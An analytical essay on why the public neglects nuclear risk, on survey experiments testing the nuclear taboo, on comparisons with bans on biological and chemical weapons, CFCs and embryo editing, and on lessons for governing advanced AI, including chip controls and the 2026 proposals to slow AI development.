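When Howard Schuman and colleagues asked Americans in the 1980s why they had not chosen nuclear war as the most important danger, the most common answer was that it was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment, inflation and budget cuts were problems "here and now". Many people also doubt that anything can be done. Britons surveyed in 1987 thought that their country was not responsible for the risk and could do nothing to remove it. Americans and Russians tend to want all countries to disarm but think this is not feasible, largely because they expect other countries to block it. Fear can also strengthen support for the weapons, since Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack are keener for their country to keep its own.

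Rendall adds several psychological explanations. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can think of an example. Plane crashes seem a greater threat than asteroid strikes, although an average American is about as likely to die from one as from the other. Asteroid strikes are very rare, but one could kill most of humanity. Most people are now too young to remember Hiroshima, and in 2019 about a quarter of young Russians could not name any use of the bomb. Some researchers also think people have a limited capacity for worry, so climate change may compete with nuclear war for attention.

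People are also poor at grasping large numbers of deaths. In one study, subjects judged a war that killed eight times as many people as another to be only twice as large. If this pattern held at every scale, perceived size would grow with the cube root of the number of deaths. A war that killed 5 billion people would seem only about four times as large as the Second World War, although it would kill about 70 times as many.

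These psychological explanations are more convincing about why people who expect a nuclear disaster pay it so little attention than about how likely they think it is. If people judged the likelihood of nuclear war mainly by how easily they could remember one, they should think it very unlikely, but their estimates are higher than the experts'. People's sense of helplessness may also be fairly accurate, since a single voter can do very little about another country's missiles.

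The neglect also varies over time. Public concern rose in the mid-1980s, in the years after the mass protests against new missiles in Europe, and Rendall argues that Mikhail Gorbachev's overtures to the West came partly from deep concern about nuclear war. People can treat the danger as urgent, but their concern has usually faded before governments removed its cause.

### Rival explanations of non-use

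Public attitudes could also make it harder for a leader to use nuclear weapons. Scholars usually attribute the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 to deterrence, a norm against nuclear use, luck, or a combination.

Deterrence is mostly self-protection. A government that holds back because it fears retaliation need not care about humanity or cooperate with anyone. But rivals sometimes maintain deterrence together. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, which left each exposed to the other's retaliation. Such cooperation counts as a collective response, unlike the luck that played some part in the worst near misses.

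A norm against nuclear use would be the clearest collective response of the three, because it depends on many states and people expecting restraint from one another. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who wrote the standard book on the nuclear taboo, found that American leaders felt strong public opposition to using the bomb after Hiroshima. She argues that this opposition was one of the main reasons they did not use it in conflicts with North Korea, China and North Vietnam. Deterrence explains these cases less easily, since North Korea and North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons at the time and China had none until 1964. It may still have played a part, because all three had ties to the Soviet Union.

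In Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*, Tannenwald says the most important restraint on using nuclear weapons is that "we think of them as different from conventional weapons". Thomas Schelling also thought the long record of non-use had created an expectation worth protecting. Others, including the political scientist T.V. Paul, prefer to call non-use a tradition, which leaders keep because breaking it would damage their country's reputation and set a bad precedent.

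Whether non-use is a taboo or a tradition affects what counts as evidence. Under a taboo, people should refuse to consider using nuclear weapons even when it would work, while under a tradition they may consider it and decide that the consequences would be too serious.

### Testing the taboo on the public

Researchers can separate the norm from deterrence by describing an enemy that cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, then asking people whether they would use the bomb. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) reported an early experiment of this kind on Americans and found only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when these were more likely than conventional ones to destroy an important target. Those who objected seemed to worry mainly about setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against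 the United States or its allies.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then recreated President Truman's choice in a modern setting. American approval of the 1945 bombings had fallen from 85% just after the war to 45% in 2015, according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*. This decline may not mean that a taboo had developed, because people who condemn a decision in hindsight might still make it under similar pressure.

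The Journalist's Resource's *Americans largely support using nukes, even against civilians* summarises the experiment, which used a representative sample of 780 American adults. Participants read that Iran had responded to sanctions by attacking an American ship, starting a long war. The United States could march on Tehran and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or try to end the war by bombing Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. Depending on the version, the bombing was a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million, or a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

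More than half of respondents preferred the smaller nuclear strike to the ground war, and almost half preferred the larger one. Majorities said they would approve of either strike, so some people would accept the larger strike if a president ordered it, even though they would not have chosen it. Most supporters said they wanted to save American lives or end the war quickly, and some blamed Iranian civilians for the war.

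Sagan and Valentino conclude that the nuclear taboo adds little to people's ordinary reluctance to kill civilians. The taboo may still have some effect, because in their own data 67% preferred the conventional attack but only 55.6% preferred the nuclear one with the same death toll.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) extended the Iran scenario in a 2024 online survey of 2,957 Americans. The researchers varied how many soldiers would die in the ground war, and one version mentioned political opposition to the war instead of military deaths. The United States was expected to win in every version.

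| Experiment | Expected American deaths in the ground war | Type of strike and civilian deaths | Preferred the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan and Valentino | 20,000 | Conventional, 100,000 | 67% |
| Sagan and Valentino | 20,000 | Nuclear, 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Sagan and Valentino | 20,000 | Nuclear, 2 million | 47.7% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Not mentioned | Nuclear, 100,000 | 13.8% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Not mentioned | Nuclear, 2 million | 14.8% |
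| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 40,000 | Nuclear, 100,000 | 50% |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | 40,000 | Nuclear, 2 million | 35.9% |

Even when the ground war would kill only 100 American soldiers, more than 20% chose a nuclear strike. In the version with 2 million civilian deaths, that means killing 20,000 civilians for each soldier saved. But about 70% of all the choices were for the ground war, and many people explained that nuclear weapons were evil or that killing civilians was wrong however many soldiers it would save. Support for a nuclear strike was also lower than in 2017, though the samples differ, since the later one consisted of paid volunteers with roughly equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats.

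The researchers then offered everyone both nuclear strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had at first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40%. Most of those supporters chose the strike that would kill 100,000, which looked moderate by comparison. A strong taboo should not depend on how many options people are given. The result also suggests that an adviser could make a nuclear attack more acceptable to a president by presenting it next to a worse one.

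Support for the death penalty and similar punitive views predicted support for the bomb. In the group that saw the smaller strike first, 43.5% of Republicans preferred it, compared with 20.6% of Democrats. This gap nearly disappeared among people with equally punitive views. The exception was the least punitive people, only 13 of whom were Republicans.

### Other countries

Americans are not unusual in their willingness to use nuclear weapons. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a similar experiment in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing and the British the least, with Americans and the French in between. In each country, a majority or nearly a majority supported nuclear use when it would work better than conventional weapons, and support fell as the number of civilian deaths rose.

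Foreign disapproval is central to the idea of a tradition of non-use, since a leader who expects none has less reputation to lose. According to Schwartz (2024), the American policy paper NSC 68 predicted in 1950 that the American public would probably rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that a larger share of people in allied countries would doubt it was just. Schwartz's experiments in the United States and India suggest otherwise. Participants were no less willing to support a nuclear attack by an ally or partner than one by their own government, and 37% to 54% supported the foreign attacks, Schwartz reports in Lawfare.

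None of the targets in Schwartz's experiments had nuclear weapons, and support for nuclear use tends to be lower when the enemy has them. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Jiyoung Ko found little support among Americans, Japanese and South Koreans for nuclear strikes on North Korea, even in retaliation. *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, a summary by the Prague research centre PRCP, reports that Russians surveyed by Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco were no more willing to use nuclear weapons against NATO after the invasion of Ukraine than before it. Smetana and Onderco suggest that talk of nuclear use became more normal in Russia while fear of NATO's retaliation grew, and that these changes cancelled out. If so, deterrence explains the stable result at least as much as a norm does.

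### Objections to hypothetical wars

A scenario can produce support for nuclear use by removing the usual reasons against it. In the Iran experiments, the bomb was guaranteed to save the soldiers, and respondents did not get the advice that military chiefs would give. They also had to choose between two kinds of killing. When Sagan and Valentino offered a diplomatic settlement that would leave Iran's supreme leader in place without political power, about as many people chose it as chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians.

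Small additions can also lower support. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid descriptions of the aftermath of a nuclear blast made people less willing to use the bomb. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery got a similar result in the Iran scenario by reminding people of ethical and legal rules against attacking civilians. In a real crisis, people would hear arguments from both sides. Sagan and Valentino have since tested opposing messages together, and CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* lists novelty among the factors that decide whether a message changes minds, meaning that an argument has more effect on people who have not already considered it.

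Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that invented scenarios lack real political stakes. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment using Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so respondents were judging a candidate they might vote for. This design is more realistic, but it makes views on nuclear weapons harder to separate from party loyalty.

These objections weaken any claim that half of Americans would demand a nuclear attack in a real war. They do less to show that the public holds a taboo against nuclear use. If people regarded nuclear use as unthinkable, a promise that it would save soldiers should not have persuaded so many of them, even in an artificial scenario.

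### Leaders and officials

The public does not order nuclear attacks, so the views of leaders and officials matter more. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American government war games held between 1958 and 1972. Senior officials and officers played out imaginary crises, then explained their decisions. Some had to make similar decisions in real life. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Pentagon official who had played games designed by Schelling remarked on how realistic they had been.

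Players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In one game, the designers had tried to make small tactical weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, gives the number of games in which Pauly found each reason for restraint:

| Reason | Games |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation or escalation | 12 |
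| Nuclear weapons would not be useful | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

Ludvik finds about a quarter of the classifications debatable, but thinks the records clearly show little support for a moral taboo among officials. The small number of ethical arguments is hard to interpret, though, because people may not bother to argue against something they all consider out of the question. Concern for reputation is also indirect evidence of a norm, because officials with no moral objection to the bomb may still hold back if they expect the rest of the world to condemn its use.

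Pauly found officials much more cautious than Stanford students who played similar games in the 1960s. Newer surveys show a similar gap. Logan's *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (2025) found American military officers and strategists significantly less willing than the public to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew more about the weapons, or cared more about the issue, answered more like the officers. PRCP's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* also reports substantial differences between elites and the public. Surveys of the public therefore probably exaggerate how willing governments are to use nuclear weapons.

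### Whether public opinion reaches the decision

Officials might still give way to a public that wanted a nuclear attack. Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Marek Vranka and Stephen Herzog tested this in a 2025 article, the subject of PRCP's *Series of policy briefs in response to scholarly article “Atomic Responsiveness”*. The researchers asked 103 British members of parliament and 406 British and 420 American government employees to imagine advising their prime minister or president after an Iranian chemical attack had killed thousands of their country's troops. Some read that about 80% of the public supported a nuclear response, and others that about 80% opposed one.

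Among the American employees, 34% were likely to advise a nuclear attack when the public opposed it, and 57% when the public supported it. The share rose from 26% to 42% among the British employees and from 19% to 35% among the members of parliament, though the parliamentary sample was too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. Public opinion made less difference when North Korea had already used nuclear weapons.

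This is the most direct evidence here that public opinion could affect a decision to use the bomb, and it means the public could push officials towards nuclear use as well as restrain them. But the invented polls were far more one-sided than opinion was in the Iran experiments, so real opinion might have a smaller effect. The government employees were also online volunteers, few of whom are likely ever to advise a leader on nuclear war.

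No survey or game can reproduce the fear, exhaustion and responsibility of a real crisis. How public opinion affects a decision also depends on the time available. In a long conventional war, a government could read polls and hear arguments for weeks before deciding. After a false warning of a missile attack, a president would have only minutes, so public opinion could affect the choice only through beliefs the president already held.

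## Comparison: other dangerous technologies, and whether the lesson carries over to AI

States have tried to restrain several dangerous technologies besides nuclear weapons, and a claim about humanity should rest on more than one case. The results range from a huge secret violation of the ban on biological weapons to the near-elimination of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The table compares five technologies on features that could explain why the results differed.

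| Technology | Military value | Substitutes | Visibility of harm | Ease of checking | Who must hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | None that deter as well | Obvious since 1945, though nobody has seen a full nuclear war | Moderate, because the key materials come from large plants | Nine owners and about two dozen capable states |
| Biological weapons | Low for most armies | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Low, because attacks are rare and can look natural | Very hard | Any state with a modern drug industry |
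| Chemical weapons | Modest against protected troops | Conventional weapons | High since the First World War | Moderate, because a useful stock weighs many tonnes | Any state with a chemical industry |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Slight | Available within years | High once scientists had measured the ozone hole | Fairly easy | A small number of producers and every country that bought from them |
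| Human germline editing | None in the near term | Embryo screening, in most cases | High for each child, low for society | Hard, because a small clinic could do it | Thousands of laboratories and clinics |

### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

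The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and broke it from the start. It was beginning a massive expansion of its programme when it signed, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. *Biopreparat*, named after the organisation behind the modern programme, reports that the Soviet military developed virulent strains of smallpox as a weapon and mass-produced the virus. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only in the 1990s, after two of its senior figures had defected (Chas, 2022).

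Most other states never built anything comparable. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War. The number of programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the ban took effect, and has since fallen. In April 2025 the US government named two countries, Russia and North Korea, as having offensive programmes.

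Cross and Carus think the main reason is that biological weapons are not much use in battle, and states will readily renounce a weapon they consider useless. Arms control theory supports this. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, a state has no reason to cheat, even when monitoring is poor, if it expects to gain less from the weapon than the cost of trying to get it. A ban without inspectors can therefore hold for most states but fail for one that values the weapon highly.

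The norm against these weapons probably matters too. Cross and Carus accept that it supports disarmament, and note that almost every state with a programme has hidden it for fear of the political consequences. But they point out that the number of programmes has not risen even though the norm has arguably weakened. If they are right, the ban is poor evidence that states will give up something they want.

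Checking for biological weapons programmes is very hard because weapons research looks almost the same as civilian biology. Much is known about Taiwan's secret nuclear weapons programme, but almost nothing about the biological weapons programme it may have had in the same period. A former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the misjudgement of the Soviet biological weapons programme the most significant American intelligence failure of the Cold War.

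Fifty-four years after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature, its members are still discussing whether to add some form of verification. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August a working group had settled the vast majority of its draft text. However, the section on verification mostly lists what later discussions might cover. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" without an agreement.

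### Chemical weapons: a ban with inspectors

Gas killed or injured more than a million people in the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use in war, but it let states keep their stocks, and many reserved the right to retaliate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also requires members to declare and destroy their weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction and visit civilian chemical plants.

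In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons stockpile. By then, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had eliminated all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared, but no treaty has done the same for nuclear warheads.

Chemical weapons were easier to give up than nuclear weapons. Troops with masks and suits can fight through gas, and armies that could hit targets accurately with conventional explosives had little need for it. It also helped that the Cold War was ending when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their stocks. Even so, Russia and the United States missed the original 2007 deadline by at least ten years.

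Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had kept using chemical weapons. Inspectors could expose the cheating but not stop it. The ban survived partly because a hidden stock of a few tonnes might kill thousands of people, whereas a few hidden hydrogen bombs could kill millions. A ban has to be closer to perfect when a single violation can do more damage.

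### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, although researchers had not yet confirmed that CFCs caused the hole.

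The Montreal Protocol at first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments turned this into an almost complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it was meant to phase out. Simulations suggest that if CFC use had kept growing, about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

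The Montreal Protocol is the best case against the strong claim that humanity cannot respond to extreme technological risks. States recognised a global danger early, gave up products that were valuable to their industries, and tightened the rules. To deal with free-riding, members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. In 2018, atmospheric measurements showed that someone was making a banned CFC again. Scientists traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

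But no country needed CFCs to defend itself, and giving them up did not make a country weaker than its rivals. Chemical companies could also sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. The case refutes the claim that humanity cannot respond to any technological risk, but not the narrower claim that it cannot respond when the technology gives a state power over others.

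### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, and the resulting child can pass the change on to its descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No worldwide treaty forbids germline editing, though many countries do.

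*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) calls the genetic manipulation of humans a notable example of restraint, because countries barely pursue it even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. That is a fair reading, but it is early to draw conclusions, because the technique still causes unintended changes to DNA and parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually avoid passing it on by screening embryos. The restraint will face a harder test if editing becomes safe and offers something that screening can't. A single violation also harms a few children rather than a whole population, so states can wait and punish it afterwards.

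### Lists of successes and failures

Nathan Sears compared ten attempts to persuade the great powers to treat something as a threat to all of humanity. He judges that those on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole at least partly succeeded. The failures he identifies include those on international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, climate change, biodiversity loss and AI.

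The count of four successes in ten depends on how the cases are divided, so it isn't a success rate. Four of the ten cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern climate change. Sears's colleague Haydn Belfield, who wrote *Nathan Sears*, also doubts that the biological weapons ban should count as a success, because the Soviet Union violated it on a large scale. Belfield would instead add the limits on missile defence as an example of great powers cooperating. They disagree partly because Sears's detailed study of the biological weapons ban covers 1968 to 1972, so it ends with the signing of the convention and leaves out most of the violations.

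The abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* lists three factors that help determine whether the great powers agree: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have influence, and what leaders believe about the threat. When these lead governments to think mainly of national security, they fear their rival more than the danger to everyone. This fits the failure to control atomic energy in 1946. But agreement among great powers may partly reflect how little they had to give up. They found it easiest to agree to give up weapons they did not much want and chemicals they could replace, and to keep the bomb from other countries.

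Grace makes a more optimistic comparison, with a longer list of valuable technologies that people have slowed or left alone because of safety or ethical concerns. It includes nuclear power, human cloning, geoengineering, some genetic modification of food, and gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators kept researchers from testing strep A vaccines on people, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace adds that economic forces are often weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn his discovery into a drug until 1939.

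Grace picked the examples by hand, so they don't show how often restraint works. If people had tried to stop 500 worrying technologies and succeeded with ten, those ten would still make an impressive list. To estimate the success rate, a researcher would have to choose the technologies by a fixed rule before looking at what happened to them. But Grace claims only that restraint is neither unheard of nor radical, and a handful of real examples is enough to support that.

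A more serious problem is that few of the technologies on the list would have let one country dominate another. Grace includes nuclear and biological weapons and perhaps chemical ones, but concedes that these may not be useful. Most of the examples are also no more than about 50 years old. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that as long as science and technology continue to advance, people will eventually obtain every important capability that is possible. Fifty years of restraint cannot refute that, though a delay that long could still be very valuable.

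### What researchers take from the nuclear case

On these five features, advanced AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like CFCs. Governments expect it to be valuable in war, and it has no substitute. People disagree about how much harm it could do. Outsiders can count computer chips far more easily than copies of a program. There are only a few leading developers, but many others are close behind.

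*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. Many of them stress the limits of the comparison. Hatz searched for works that use the comparison, so the number of works is not evidence that it is a good one.

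Some of the lessons for AI are warnings. Toby Ord notes that Soviet spies got through even the Manhattan Project's security. He concludes that an AI developer could not rely on secrecy to keep a long lead, and so should not leave safety research until just before it builds a dangerous system. Boudreaux and colleagues note that Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve American dominance. They expect a country that is behind in AI to reject any deal that locks in its rival's lead.

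Other researchers borrow the language of nuclear strategy. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each great power could sabotage its rivals' AI facilities, and the threat of sabotage deters them all from racing for dominance. Stafford and colleagues combine theories of arms races and patent competition. In their model, spending on safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

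Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are not very similar, because it supplies concepts, shows what is unlikely to work for AI, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, revive the 1946 idea of an international authority with real control over a technology. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it does not show that states would succeed with AI where they failed with the bomb.

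### Chips as the new uranium

The most practical lesson is about scarce inputs. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and training the most capable AI models requires very large numbers of advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, consider this an important similarity and report that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. In Asterisk, Robichaud also thinks that computing power is probably AI's choke point, but warns that it is hard to tell whether someone is using it for good or ill.

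*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips and rates how close each is to working. Some are available now. Cloud companies record which chips a customer uses and for how long, and electricity meters can reveal a large data centre. But power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.

Software can identify AI training with 95% accuracy when users are not trying to hide it. Even then, most of the jobs it flags could be false alarms. If 1% of the large jobs on a network are AI training and the software classifies 95% of each kind of job correctly, it would flag about 6% of all jobs, and only about one in six of those would be AI training. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when users disguise their work.

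The tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. Tamper-resistant chips that count their own calculations could show whether a country was keeping to a limit. Ansari cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread enough. If work had started in April 2026, they would be widespread enough between late 2031 and early 2034. The computing used to train the leading models has been doubling about every six months. At that rate, it would grow about 2,000-fold between April 2026 and late 2031.

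Ansari also warns that the opportunity may not last, because controlling AI through hardware depends on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further and denies that AI has any input comparable to uranium. It cites the large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, the prospect that Chinese manufacturers will catch up, and programs that need fewer chips.

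These are good reasons to doubt that chip controls could permanently stop the spread of AI, but they are weaker objections to temporary limits on the largest training runs. Export controls did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from getting the bomb, but the delay they caused mattered. Ansari thinks AI hardware needs only to make cheating evident, as IAEA safeguards try to do, rather than impossible.

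### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. AI Frontiers notes that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI could be useful in almost every industry. Strict limits on AI would therefore block many more benefits, and more people would oppose them. Private companies build most of the models. Klyman and Piliero report that firms produced 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two. A treaty between governments would work only if each could control its own companies. The Outer Space Treaty offers a precedent, since it holds states responsible for what their companies do in space.

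The most awkward difference is that AI models can be copied. North Korea had to make its own plutonium, but anyone who obtains the file containing a trained model can run it on suitable machines and pass it on. Users can also cheaply remove a model's safety restrictions by training it a little more. Once a developer has released the file, or a thief has stolen it, there is no equivalent of the safeguards that account for every kilogram of uranium. Chip controls would then limit only how many copies people could run and whether they could train a better model.

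AI also lacks an agreed test of danger. Robichaud pointed out in 2023 that nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like and which activities could lead to a bomb, while experts had not agreed on which AI activities are unsafe. Klyman and Piliero similarly argue that a country can run a power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, but the same AI system that helps to design a medicine might help to design a nerve agent.

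The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich thinks this contrast exaggerates how clear the nuclear rules were. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she observes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that governments drew it through long negotiations. The dispute over Iran's uranium enrichment fits this description well. Still, nuclear negotiators could start from the physical fact that a bomb requires a certain amount of a certain material. AI negotiators would have to start from indirect measures. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and Ansari notes that regulators rely on developers to report the number.

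AI Frontiers also argues that the benefits grow differently. Getting even one crude bomb greatly changes a country's position, but a slightly better AI model is usually only slightly more useful. This could make arms control easier for AI, since a small violation would not shift the balance of power much. AI Frontiers accepts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but considers this unproven. If it is possible, a secret AI project could matter as much as a secret nuclear arsenal in a disarmed world, and monitoring would have to be very good.

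Both sets of critics therefore recommend other approaches. AI Frontiers prefers bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as aviation and telecommunications. Klyman and Piliero suggest limits on behaviour, like Barack Obama and Xi Jinping's 2015 promise not to steal companies' secrets through cyberattacks. They would also require developers to assess a model's risks before release, as laboratories do for research on dangerous pathogens. These ideas suit many ordinary harms from AI, but they are weaker against a system that is dangerous to build at all, because a promise about how to use it comes too late.

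### "The possible is not inevitable"

Robichaud and Rendall draw opposite lessons from the nuclear record. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible. Robichaud replies that the limited spread of the bomb shows that "the possible is not inevitable". In Robichaud's view, weak early rules for AI would not be a reason to despair, since governments can tighten them after scares, as they did with the non-proliferation rules. Norms of caution might also emerge around AI systems that can improve themselves. But Robichaud concedes that the norm against using nuclear weapons grew out of the horrors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

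Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* presents the lock-in of nuclear weapons as a cautionary tale. Rendall thinks AI could follow the same path, and illustrates this with an image from a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In the image, companies are climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, except the top one, which explodes and kills everybody, and nobody knows which rung is the top.

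Suppose each new rung multiplies a company's winnings by five but has a 5% chance of setting off the explosion that kills everyone. A company that cares only about its average winnings, and counts death as winning nothing, will keep climbing, because each step multiplies that average by 0.95 × 5, or 4.75. It would stop only if the chance of an explosion at the next step exceeded 80%. After 14 steps, the chance that everyone is still alive is below 50%. Anyone who valued their life much more than the money would stop sooner, but most of the people at risk are not on the ladder and have no say. A company may also expect its rivals to keep climbing if it stops.

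The ladder analogy assumes that the danger lasts for as long as people climb. Many researchers see superintelligence as a single dangerous transition, after which humanity would be safe if it had given the system its own goals. Rendall doubts this because making AI safe may be a long, messy process with no clear end, and a solution might not last. If the transition view is right, nuclear deterrence is a poor model for AI, since deterrence has to work indefinitely.

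The two lessons apply to different groups. Most nuclear restraint came before a weapons programme was properly under way, so Robichaud's lesson is most relevant to governments and companies that have not yet entered the race to build the most powerful AI. The leading developers are already well into that race, and their position is closer to that of the nuclear-armed states.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

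Some people developing AI have asked for help slowing down. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

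Amodei set out a plan for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit.

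That suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford evaluators and paperwork more easily than a small one. But a waiting period would most restrict the developer with the strongest model, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Another objection is that an American law would not bind China. If the United States waited and China did not, the United States would be like a country that disarmed alone. If both agreed to wait, China might complain that the deal preserved an American lead, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

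Nuclear rules came slowly. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened 12 years after Hiroshima, states signed the NPT after 23 years, and the tougher inspections of the Additional Protocol came after 52. If AI rules followed the same timetable from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, an agency would open in 2034, states would sign a treaty in 2045, and tougher inspections would come in 2074. Some AI rules have come faster. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

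ChatGPT may not be the right starting point, because its release was not an event like Hiroshima. If the most dangerous systems have yet to be built, the 2026 proposals are closer to Niels Bohr's warnings in 1944, which were early and accurate but changed very little. Bohr, however, was an outside adviser whom Churchill distrusted, while the people now asking for limits run several of the leading companies and could slow their own work. So far they have mostly asked for rules that would also bind their competitors, as one would expect in a collective-action problem.

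The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is short even by AI's standards, since the computing used for the largest training runs has recently doubled about every six months. An international agreement could require a longer wait, but it would probably have to begin before chips that can report their own use are widespread. Inspectors would therefore rely on billing records, power meters and visits to data centres, much as SALT I relied on satellites that could already count missile silos.
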